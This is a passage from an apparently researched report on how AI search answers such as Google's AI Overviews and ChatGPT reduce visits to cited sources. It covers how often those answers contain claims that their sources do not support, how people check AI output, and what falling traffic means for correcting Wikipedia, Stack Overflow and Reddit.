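Pew's second problem was that its researchers never saw the original results pages. They ran every search again in April and assumed that the new page matched the one the person had seen in March. If Google had added or removed a summary in the meantime, they put the search in the wrong group, which would usually make the two groups look more alike. They also counted a click on a result only if the next page matched a link from the April search. This may be one reason their click rates are so much lower than the experiment's, and it makes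 the ratio between the two groups' rates more useful than either rate alone. Google told reporters that the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset," according to PPC Land. The method did have flaws, but experiments without those flaws have since found a loss of similar size.

The 1 percent figure matters most for checking an AI answer because it covers the pages cited to support that answer. It is slightly too low, since Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary, but it is still comparable to the 0.29 percent of Wikipedia page views in which readers clicked on a reference. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that links inside Overviews accounted for about 8 percent of all clicks in the experiment. Most people who click go to the ordinary results, where they might notice that another page disagrees with the Overview, but they won't find out whether the cited page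 says what the Overview claims.

### The zero-click figures

The most widely quoted numbers come from SparkToro, a company that sells audience research software. SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches* (2026) reports that 68.01 percent of US Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, up from 60.45 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from Datos's panel and the 2026 figure from Similarweb's, so the people and devices measured also changed. SparkToro calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges."

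The definition of a zero-click search also makes the rise hard to interpret. SparkToro includes searches where the person does nothing more (39 percent of all searches) and searches where she then searches again (29 percent). Nearly all of the rise since 2024 came from people searching again. Someone who rewords her search twice and then opens a page has made two zero-click searches, even though she reached a page. The figure could also understate lost visits, because SparkToro counts a visit to YouTube or Google Maps as a click and leaves out Google's mobile app, where it expects clicks to be even rarer.

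Two trade publications reported conflicting counts, from the same study, of clicks that reach websites outside Google. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* gives 232 clicks per 1,000 searches, while Search Engine Roundtable gives 276. Neither follows from the published percentages. If 32 percent of searches produce a click and 66 percent of clicks go to outside websites, the count is 211, assuming one click each. Searches with several clicks would raise it by an unknown amount. The count for 2024 was 360, so the fall since then is 36 percent using the first figure and 23 percent using the second, and it is safer to use neither.

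At least one set of figures shows the opposite trend. For keywords that trigger an Overview, the share of searches without a click fell from more than 45 percent in January 2025 to 38 percent that October, according to Semrush data in AdExchanger. People may have started clicking more as they got used to Overviews. Or Google may have added Overviews to searches on which people had always clicked more, which would lower the share without anyone changing their habits.

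The largest estimates come from comparisons over several years. *New Research* (2026), by the search marketing company Ahrefs, compared click rates for 300,000 keywords in December 2023 and December 2025 and puts the loss at 58 percent. Much else about search changed over those two years, so the effect of the Overviews is hard to isolate. The figure also covers only the top-ranked page, which loses more than the others. In the experiment, an Overview at the top of the page cut clicks on the first result by nearly half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, so the two studies differ less when both measure the top result.

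Individual publishers' losses are even harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. Google didn't launch Overviews for all US users until two years into that period.

### How often AI Overviews appear

The total loss depends on what share of searches have an Overview, and published estimates of that share vary widely. The July 2026 figures in the table are from Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

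| Measured by | Period | Searches with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | March 2025 | 18% |
| Similarweb | mid-2025 | 15% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Similarweb | July 2026 | 43% |
| Semrush | July 2026 | 48% |

Growth explains most of the spread between estimates. Similarweb's estimate almost tripled in a year, so a figure that was right at the time can now be badly out of date. But dates don't explain all of the spread, since SparkToro's report, which covers early 2026, says only that Overviews appear on more than 20 percent of searches.

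The mix of searches explains some of the remaining difference. In Pew's data, 8 percent of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53 percent of those with ten words or more. The revised experiment found Overviews on 53 percent of searches for information, 15 percent of searches for a particular website and 6 percent of searches for something to buy. The average was 41 percent because 71 percent of its participants' searches were for information. If only 30 percent had been for information and most of the others had been for websites the participants already knew, they would have seen Overviews about a quarter of the time. A study by Aral and colleagues found Overviews on 67 percent of the queries on a list the researchers chose.

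If each Overview still removes 40 percent of clicks, the spread of Overviews from 15 to 43 percent of searches would have nearly tripled the number of lost visits in a year. But Google might have started with the searches where an Overview most easily replaces a visit, in which case the newer Overviews each remove fewer clicks.

### Visits from chatbots

Chatbots send people to websites much less often than Google does. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Households followed a link in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1 percent of Google searches. Almost three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it during those ten months, compared with fewer than one in ten of those that used Google.

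The comparison makes ChatGPT look somewhat worse than it is. Many sessions, such as those asking for help with a letter, don't involve finding a source, and ChatGPT answers some questions without searching the web. A session can also contain several questions, which has the opposite effect because it gives the person more chances to click. The links people follow from ChatGPT lead to reference, academic and technical sites more often than the links they follow from Google. Some of those visits may be to check the answer, though others are probably just to open a software tool.

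These records are also more than a year old. ChatGPT sent 1.2 billion visits to publishers' sites in three months of late 2025, 52 percent more than a year earlier, according to Similarweb figures in AdExchanger. That is about 400 million a month across all publishers, while English Wikipedia alone lost an estimated 100 million a month. According to more recent Similarweb figures summarized by Drecksler (2026), only 6.8 percent of US desktop queries to ChatGPT in May 2026 produced an answer with cited sources, so readers who doubted the other answers had no source to click on. By November 2026, according to OpenAI, people were making a fifth as many searches through ChatGPT as through Google.

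Chatbots can also reduce visits by replacing Google searches. Shi and colleagues found that households' use of ordinary search engines rose briefly after they started using ChatGPT and then fell, by about 39 percent after five to seven months. Those households chose when to start, so other changes in their lives could explain the drop. The researchers therefore looked at February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They detected no overall change in ordinary searches, but households that had searched relatively little before made about 36 percent fewer.

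Websites also receive automated visits from AI systems that fetch pages to write answers. A site that counts every request could report steady traffic while losing human readers. The Wikipedia study avoids this problem because Wikimedia's search data include only human visits, and Shi and colleagues avoid it by counting only pages that someone's browser loaded in the foreground.

### Google's case that the lost clicks were worth little

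Google disputes that AI Overviews are reducing useful traffic to websites. Liz Reid, who runs its search division, has said that total clicks are "relatively stable" and that Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks," in which someone finds a fact and leaves. According to Google, the remaining clicks are of higher quality. It hasn't published data to support these claims.

Total clicks could have stayed stable if people searched more. According to SparkToro's figures, the share of searches with a click fell by 23 percent between 2024 and 2026, so the number of searches would have had to grow by about 30 percent to make up for it. Even then, people would be opening sources for a smaller share of answers, so each answer would be less likely to be checked.

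The experiment directly tests the quality claim. If Overviews removed mostly worthless visits, hiding the Overviews should bring those visits back and lower the average quality of visits. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* gives the results from the June revision. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab ended with a return to the results page, and roughly 18 percent of visits ended within ten seconds. Time spent on the website didn't differ measurably either.

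That is fairly strong evidence against Google's position, because the extra clicks made up about 40 percent of all clicks in the group without Overviews. If those extra clicks had been twice as likely as the others to end within ten seconds, about 25 percent of all clicks in that group would have ended that quickly. A smaller difference could have gone undetected.

Even if Google's argument were correct, though, it would be irrelevant to incidental verification. The analyst who caught the wrong Boeing figure in a few seconds made a bounce click. An advertiser might reasonably prefer a ten-minute visit, but the historians who spent longest on the misleading pediatrics page showed that a long visit isn't necessarily careful.

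### Who still clicks

A reader who doesn't click through to a source loses a chance to check it, but might not have checked it anyway. The number of checks lost therefore depends on which readers stopped clicking, and none of these studies recorded whether anyone found an error.

There is some evidence that people who are wary of AI keep more of their old clicking habits. Before the experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how comfortable they were with using AI tools to find information. The comfortable participants made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than the others when the Overviews were visible, but the two groups clicked almost equally often when the Overviews were hidden.

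People who were less comfortable with AI still made about 0.15 fewer clicks per search when Overviews were visible, compared with about 0.28 fewer for the comfortable group. When the researchers asked about trust in AI information instead, the difference between the groups was smaller and could have been due to chance. General unease about AI is also a poor measure of whether someone doubts a particular answer, and a worse measure of whether they know the subject.

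## Errors in AI answers and how often readers look for them

Not opening a source matters only if the page would have shown the reader that the answer was wrong. In spring 2026, the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, and most Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Few readers find out, because hardly anyone opens the cited pages, and people who do check an answer usually search elsewhere.

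### AI Overviews compared with their sources

Google has said that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might," because the model writes from pages it has just retrieved. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI model presents as fact. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested Google's statement in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by running 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April. They collected 7,583 Overviews and saved the text of the cited pages to measure claim fidelity, which is how far the cited pages support the statements in an AI answer.

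A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, judged the Overviews in two steps. It first split each Overview into single facts that make sense on their own. For example, it split a sentence giving the dates, city and venues of the 2026 NFL Draft into one claim about the dates and city and another about the venues. It then compared each claim with the full text of all the pages the Overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

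| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023) | 1.4% |
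| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a flyby) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for Coachella are available on AXS | 7.0% |

The cited pages therefore contradicted or disagreed about 4.1 percent of the claims and didn't address another 7.0 percent. Overviews averaged 13 claims, so there was about one contradicted or disputed claim for every two Overviews. The cited pages supported every claim in 42 percent of Overviews, compared with perhaps a quarter if the unsupported claims had been scattered at random. Unsupported claims tend to cluster, so a reader who finds one has good reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

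Opening the source would help more with some of these errors than with others. Anyone who opened the right page about Artemis II would learn that the spacecraft was going to loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A reader checking the Coachella claim would find other ticket sellers and no mention of AXS, which doesn't prove that AXS had no tickets. To be sure that no source mentioned AXS, the reader would have to read every cited page, and a typical Overview cites eight. The judging was lenient, because one supporting page was enough if no other cited page contradicted it. A reader who opens a single link will often miss support that exists on another page.

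### What the audit could have got wrong

Xu and colleagues checked both steps by hand. In a sample of 100 Overviews, the model extracted 1,379 claims, only 24 of them faulty, but missed 273 facts, about 17 percent of the total. The overall error rate would be too low if the missed facts were less well supported than the extracted ones. For the second step, two people relabeled 100 claims and agreed with the model on 98. In both disagreements, the model had overstated how well the claim was supported.

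That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the sample contained 20 claims for each label, while 85 percent of all claims are labeled "clear." One of the 20 sampled "clear" labels was wrong. If the same proportion held for every "clear" label, about 4 percent of all claims would be rated too generously, although some of them might only move down to "vague." Twenty claims are too few to estimate this rate reliably.

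A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which received 14 percent of the citations. A claim labeled "omitted" might have come from a video. Xu and colleagues calculated that if these sites supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the Overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 to 5.3 percent. But this is too generous under their own labeling rules, because a claim that a web page contradicts and a video supports should count as ambiguous, which is still a failure. Counting only the omitted claims as supported gives a minimum of about 6.7 percent.

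Some pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them. An Overview might have given the right temperature, but the weather page showed a different one a few hours later. Mainly for this reason, only 48 percent of the claims about climate and weather passed. Such claims made up a small part of the sample, and once the researchers set aside searches about live information in other topics, every topic except climate had a pass rate between 86 and 95 percent. Trending searches, half of which were about sports, aren't typical of what people look up.

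The audit checked Overviews only against their sources, so a claim that accurately repeated a web page's mistake would be labeled "clear." In an analysis for the *New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi also checked whether the answers were true. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found that Overviews answered 85 percent correctly with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91 percent with Gemini 3. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* dates the two rounds of searches to October and February and says the questions came from a standard factual benchmark.

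The answers improved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 but became harder to check. The share of correct answers that could not be verified from the linked pages rose from 37 percent to 56 percent. The *Times* article calls these answers "ungrounded." *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) goes too far with the word "untrustworthy," since an answer with an inadequate link can still be right. Google said that the study had "serious holes."

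Oumi's 56 percent doesn't conflict with the 11 percent in the audit, because Oumi counted answers and Xu and colleagues counted claims. In the audit, 58 percent of Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. That is close to Oumi's figure, though the match may be partly luck because the two studies used different questions.

Entirely invented sources are a much smaller problem. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts them at 1 to 2 percent of citations across the platforms it covers. Since nearly every link leads to a real page, a reader has to read the page to find the usual kind of error, not just check that the link works.

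### Good publishers and unsupported claims

The sources were fairly good. Xu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of websites' credibility. Reuters scores 1.0, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Pages cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same first page, and scored higher in all 19 topics. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which sorted sites into broad categories, found the opposite.

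Much of this advantage seems to come from avoiding social media such as Facebook. Posts and videos that no editor had vetted made up 14 percent of the pages cited in Overviews and 41 percent of the ordinary results. The advantage disappeared under a different measure, based on how news sites link to each other. Even on the original scale, it shrank to 0.005 among the sites that both measures cover. Overviews therefore probably don't pick better news sites than ordinary search does.

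However, Xu and colleagues found that source quality and claim fidelity were largely independent. Source quality averaged 0.75 for business and finance and 0.63 for technology, but the share of supported claims, excluding live information, was similar, at 91 percent for business and finance and 89 percent for technology. Jobs and education had better sources than technology, averaging 0.69, but slightly lower fidelity, at 88 percent.

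This makes sense because a credibility score describes the publisher, while many of the errors arise when the model condenses several pages into a few sentences. The analyst's wrong figure, for instance, came from Boeing's own annual results. If seeing Boeing's name under the AI answer had reassured her, she would have checked the publisher but not the claim.

The fact checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study were judging websites directly, so knowing who ran a site gave them most of what they needed. Someone reading an AI answer also needs to know whether the site supports the sentence that cites it. A famous name may make the reader less likely to check, because it seems to settle the question.

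Google's answers matched their cited sources most closely on the topics where mistakes are most dangerous. The cited pages supported 95 percent of claims about health and 94 percent of those about politics. But each answer contains about a dozen claims, so a person with medical questions is still likely to meet an unsupported one sooner or later.

### Whether people open the links

In ordinary use, people click on a cited source in about 1 percent of visits to a page with an Overview, according to Chapekis and colleagues. If they pick one of eight links at random, and only one leads to a page that contradicts a particular claim, they open that page in about an eighth of 1 percent of visits. Using the invented rates from earlier, in which 5 percent of those readers notice the error and 1 percent of those who notice report it, the first report would come after 1.6 million readers on average.

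That many people probably never read the same Overview. Xu and colleagues often ran the same search on different days. When the search produced an Overview both times, the text was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases, and the two sets of links overlapped by 16 percent on average. The earlier formula assumed that everyone reads the same claim on the same page, as readers of a newspaper or a Wikipedia article do. If one person reports a wrong sentence in an Overview, the next person may see the same mistake in different words, with different sources.

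People open links more often when they are asked to judge an answer, but still not very often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of nine chatbots' answers to questions such as why leaves change color in the fall and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. They gave the students no instructions about references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of the nine, at about 22 percent for hovering over references and 12 percent for clicking them.

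The students were satisfied anyway, with average ratings mostly above 4 out of 5. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when it came from Qwen, whose references had scored worst for accuracy in a separate part of the study. But the researchers hadn't planted any errors, so the students may have been right to be satisfied, and most people wouldn't feel a need to check an answer about why leaves turn red. Twelve students are also too few to rank nine chatbots, and cursor movements don't show whether someone has read a reference that is already visible.

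### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer on the screen. They planted errors in three of the six answers each person saw. Participants could open any page they liked, and a button took them straight to a Google search. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

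Most participants checked either every answer or none. Not counting other AI tools, 82 opened an outside source for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who generally trusted chatbots checked less often, and participants checked somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the person and not on the answer.

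If people behave this way outside the laboratory, an error that many people read will reach some who always check. If a report has only one reader, catching an error depends entirely on whether that person checks, and about a third of these participants never did.

The participants who did check almost never used the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1 percent of the non-AI pages they opened. They typically ran a new search instead. That is a reasonable way to find out whether an answer is true, and arguably better than reading the source the chatbot chose. But it won't show that the cited page fails to support the answer, so even people who always check could miss the errors found in the Overview audit.

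People who opened more web pages didn't get more answers right, but this is weak evidence against visiting sources, because the researchers had made the questions unusually hard to check. For the chatbot's wrong answer, they chose the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, but Wikipedia's article on the subject also ranked Venezuela higher. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and on a question like this they could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot and stop there.

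The experiment therefore shows that a quick search doesn't help much when the information online is itself confused. Other research suggests that searching can do harm. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. Neither result is much evidence about plain factual questions that a good web page answers, such as what Boeing spent in 2022.

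Half of the participants got a warm version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They didn't check less than the others, but they agreed with its wrong answers more often. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's friendliness when the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust.

These results probably overstate how much people check. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. The researchers also removed anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Excluding people who weren't trying was reasonable, but such people also read AI answers outside experiments.

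### What people say about checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and the Ad Council, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The survey also included an open question about whether, why and how people check AI output. Among the 890 people who gave usable replies, 75 percent said they check at least sometimes, including 13 percent who said they always do. Another 24 percent said they check rarely or not at all.

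Common reasons for checking AI answers were past mistakes and the embarrassment of sending something wrong to a client. People who don't check said the task was unimportant, they trusted the tool, or checking would defeat the purpose. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote. Another trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet."

A quarter of the replies mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, usually through a search engine. Some people open the links in the answer, and a few compare several AI tools. Other respondents used "checking" to mean just looking over the grammar or tone, and 11 percent said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people will miss errors that are hard to spot, and the wrong Boeing figure was one such error.

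It is possible for 75 percent of people to check AI answers while only 1 percent of visits include a click on a cited source, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of visits. If three quarters of users each checked one answer in 20, people would check fewer than 4 percent of answers. Many of those checks would be new searches, which don't count as clicks on a cited source. People could therefore have reported their habits honestly, although they may well remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't.

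Yazan and colleagues had both logs and participants' own descriptions of when they check. Only 33 participants said they always check, and 115 described rules for when to check. Yet 82 had opened non-AI sources for every question, and only 54 had opened them for just some questions. Many participants seem to have checked out of habit but described it as a case-by-case judgment. However, all six questions were hard, so someone with a sensible rule might have checked every one.

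*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch at a technology company that had added AI answers to its human resources system. Of 25 employees surveyed, 13 said they never or rarely clicked on the sources. In ten interviews, however, employees described building trust by checking sources, comparing systems and asking colleagues. Some interviewees had helped introduce or manage the system, and presumably cared more than most employees about where its answers came from. When an answer was poor, 19 of the 25 surveyed said they would rephrase the question, which produces another AI answer and may not lead them to the source document.

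### Asking a second chatbot

Asking another chatbot the same question takes seconds, and the second system may retrieve different pages and give a different answer. A reader who sees two conflicting answers at least knows there is something to resolve. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims either with a chatbot's help or by reading Wikipedia passages. The chatbot users were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong.

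Whether a second chatbot exposes an error depends partly on how the reader asks. Suppose the analyst has the wrong Boeing figure from one chatbot. If she asks a second one what Boeing's costs were in 2022, it may well find $63.1 billion, and she will check the annual results because the two answers disagree. If she instead pastes in the first answer and asks for help explaining the loss, the second chatbot may explain it without checking the figure. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* (2026) that people who pass one model's output to another also pass on its framing and assumptions, which creates an "illusion of independent validation." He gives no data. His advice to add new information or question the assumptions at each step would help in the Boeing case, but it would take up some of the time that the second chatbot was supposed to save.

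In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted more AI sources, including other chatbots and Google's AI summaries, got more answers right, while people who consulted more ordinary websites didn't. The researchers suggest that checking with other AI tools could be an alternative to web search.

A further analysis in the same study makes it doubtful that consulting more AI sources improved accuracy. It separated differences between people from differences within the same person. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more than usual, as they should have been if the extra AI answers helped. More likely, people who like to consult several AI tools are also better at this kind of question for some other reason.

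People who used more AI sources were more likely to choose the right answer when the first chatbot was right, but extra AI sources made no detectable difference when it was wrong. On this evidence, a second AI tool helps keep people from abandoning a correct answer but isn't much good at catching errors.

This was a hard test for the second chatbot because the researchers chose questions that AI systems tend to get wrong, after finding that current models could answer most of the questions that older ones had missed. Different AI systems also tend to make mistakes on the same questions (correlated errors), and choosing hard questions makes these shared mistakes more likely. A second chatbot would presumably catch more errors on everyday questions. The browser extension didn't record the other AI tools' answers, so nobody knows how often they repeated the first chatbot's mistake.

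A reader who checks one chatbot's answer by asking another doesn't see the source page, so she is less likely to notice a mistake on it, even when the second chatbot is right. Suppose one chatbot takes a wrong date from a Wikipedia article and another finds the right date elsewhere. The reader can resolve the disagreement with a third question and never open the article, so the wrong date stays there.

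## What happens to sources when fewer people visit them

When fewer people open a page, fewer people can correct it. Since chatbots became popular, people have posted much less on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Editing on Wikipedia has not clearly declined, and discussion on Reddit has grown. None of the studies cited here measures whether errors now stay on these sites longer.

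### The correction loop

Suppose a Wikipedia article gives the wrong opening year for a bridge. A woman who grew up nearby opens the article to find out who designed the bridge, notices the wrong year and corrects it. Everyone who opens the article afterwards gets the right year. So does any AI system that retrieves the page, although a model that learned the wrong year in training may keep repeating it. If the error were on a newspaper's website, she would have to write to the editor and hope for a response.

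Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, says Wikipedia's most successful source of new contributors has always been readers who notice an error or a gap in an article and click "edit." One visit can therefore lead to a correction and hundreds more over the following years.

If the woman asks an AI system who designed the bridge, the answer may not mention the opening year, so she has no chance to notice the mistake. If the answer does include the wrong year, she can still follow the link and fix the article, but that is extra work when she already has the designer's name. She could complain to the AI company instead, but even if the company fixed its answer, the article would still be wrong for everyone else who used it.

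Sometimes the page is right and the AI system makes a mistake, for example by taking a figure from the wrong column. The page's editors then have nothing to fix, and only the AI company can act on a complaint.

Automated traffic already makes up 35 percent of Wikipedia's total, according to *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a white paper for Wikimedia's Swiss chapter. A program that collects text for an AI model will normally copy an error, such as a wrong year, along with everything else.

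### Corrections and money

A source that loses visitors can lose money as well as corrections. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, estimates in a draft plan from April 2026 that the site has about 1.5 billion readers a month, counted by device. About 7.7 million people donate (0.51 percent of readers) and 273,000 edit (0.02 percent). More than 99 percent of readers therefore do neither, and losing some of them would do little direct harm, but nobody knows which of them would have become editors.

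When fewer people visit a source, it can lose both money and corrections from readers, and the money is easier to replace. Since 2021, Wikimedia Enterprise has sold companies fast, reliable access to Wikipedia's content, and Google was its first paying customer. Such payments can keep the servers running, but they don't replace the readers who would notice an error such as the wrong opening year for a bridge.

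Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, so they could keep correcting articles for some time after donations fell. A newspaper has to pay its reporters and whoever handles complaints, so a loss of income would affect it sooner. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn that lower traffic could reduce publishers' advertising and subscriptions, and with them the incentive to maintain what they publish. They give this as a reason to study traffic but don't test it.

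One site's loss of income can also make another site harder to correct. Wikipedia's editors rely on newspapers, journals and other websites as references. Tarkowski and Valdelli point out that some publishers are responding to AI with paywalls and tools that block bots, which makes it harder for editors to use those sources.

### Wikipedia's editors

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8 percent lower than a year earlier, which it blamed on generative AI and social media. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, it warned that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content." By March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) said in its bulletin that the drop in readers was already affecting new accounts and contributions.

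The bulletin gave no figures for this, but it announced an experiment to measure how many readers create accounts and whether the rate depends on how they reached the site. The results would help show how many future editors Wikipedia loses along with its search traffic. The July white paper still listed a fall in editing caused by AI among the "more hypothetical" effects, even though the decline in human page views had reached 11.7 percent in the first five months of 2026.

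Wikipedia was attracting fewer new contributors long before AI answers existed. According to Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37 percent. He calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" and says the quality of the content has improved. His figures suggest that experienced editors are doing more of the work. If they stay for many years, a shortage of new editors could be slow to show up as uncorrected errors. Edit counts are also a poor measure of corrections, because an edit may only add a paragraph or move a comma.

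Regular editors may not depend much on Google, since a person who edits every evening presumably goes straight to Wikipedia. Of all Wikipedia's visitors, the Foundation says that nearly 90 percent have historically come from Google, while Tarkowski and Valdelli put search engines' share of human traffic at 48 percent in 2022 and 36 percent in 2025. One possible reason for the gap is that someone who arrives from Google may then read several more pages.

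Studies have found little effect of ChatGPT on Wikipedia editing. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared six language editions from countries where ChatGPT was available with six from countries where it wasn't. Page views seemed to grow less where people could use ChatGPT, but there was no evidence of an effect on edits or the number of editors. The paper suggests that editing may be harder to replace than reading because it is more social.

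Totals for a whole language edition could hide losses on particular articles, so Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked at 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to write an encyclopedia article from each title. They then split the real articles into two halves by how closely GPT-3.5's text resembled them, and compared the halves before and after ChatGPT's launch.

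Among articles up to six months old, the similar half did worse than the dissimilar half by about 29,000 views per article per month. Views of the similar articles stayed roughly flat while views of the dissimilar articles rose. The similar half also did worse by about seven edits, but the margin of error includes zero. For articles older than ten months, there was no significant difference in edits.

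ChatGPT may not explain the whole gap. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it probably imitated articles about later events poorly. If the dissimilar half contained more articles about current news, a busy year for news could have raised that half's views and edits regardless of ChatGPT. The study also covers only articles that were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month. Popular new articles attract many editors, so the result may not hold for obscure ones.

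### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, anyone can vote on an answer or point out a mistake in it, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead gets a private answer, so no passing expert will notice a mistake in it, and it won't help the next person with the same problem.

Posting on Stack Overflow fell soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods* (2023), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared the site with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, where they expected ChatGPT to be less of a substitute. They estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting by 15.6 percent. The version published in 2024 reports a 25 percent drop in questions within six months, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026).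 That paper also cites a 2024 study by Burtch, Lee and Chen, which found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow but found no comparable decline on Reddit.

The number of answers fell along with the number of questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 543,533 answers in a period before ChatGPT's release and 425,391 afterwards, a drop of 22 percent. The number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26 percent. Of these measures, accepted answers are the closest to a completed check, because the person who asked has often tried the solution. But this is a simple before-and-after comparison, so it would include any decline already under way.

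The answers that remain aren't necessarily worse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that voting stayed fairly stable, and took this as a sign that the quality of posts hadn't changed much. But votes on new posts are little evidence of whether old ones are still correct. An answer that was correct in 2015 can stop working when the software changes, and it won't be corrected unless somebody notices.

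Questions on Stack Overflow have shifted from basic to advanced since ChatGPT's release. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33 percent before the release to 6.7 percent three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily, where a chatbot had the most material to learn from.

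These percentages don't show that people are asking more advanced questions. The share of advanced questions grew about 3.6 times, so if the total number of questions fell by more than about 72 percent, the number of advanced questions fell too.

Losing easy questions may not matter much for new knowledge, because many of them probably had good answers already. But it could make those answers harder to keep up to date. Beginners often follow instructions exactly, so they are well placed to discover that an old answer no longer works. If they ask a chatbot instead, there may be nobody to leave a comment warning the next reader.

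### Why Reddit gained

Google doesn't let AI Overviews cite Reddit's adult communities, although ordinary search results still list them. Zhang and colleagues used this rule to estimate the effect of the Overviews on Reddit. They followed 70,683 general communities and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025. They used August 2024, when Google brought Overviews to six more countries, as the starting point. Relative to the adult communities, daily comments in the general ones rose by 12.0 percent and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent.

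The similar size of the two increases suggests that more people joined in, rather than the same people writing more. That is better for corrections, since a newcomer may know something the regulars don't. Comments rose by 56 percent in small communities (roughly 240 to 2,080 subscribers) and by 10 percent in the largest. Extra visitors should help most in small communities, where few people might otherwise catch an error.

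The 12 percent estimate is probably too high. Comments in general communities rose from about 105 to 115 a day, an increase of 8.7 percent. The rest of the estimated gain comes from a fall in the adult communities, from about 32 to 29. If the adult communities were shrinking for other reasons, that part of the estimate is unrelated to Overviews. Zhang and colleagues argue against this, noting that activity in the adult communities stayed roughly flat after the rollout.

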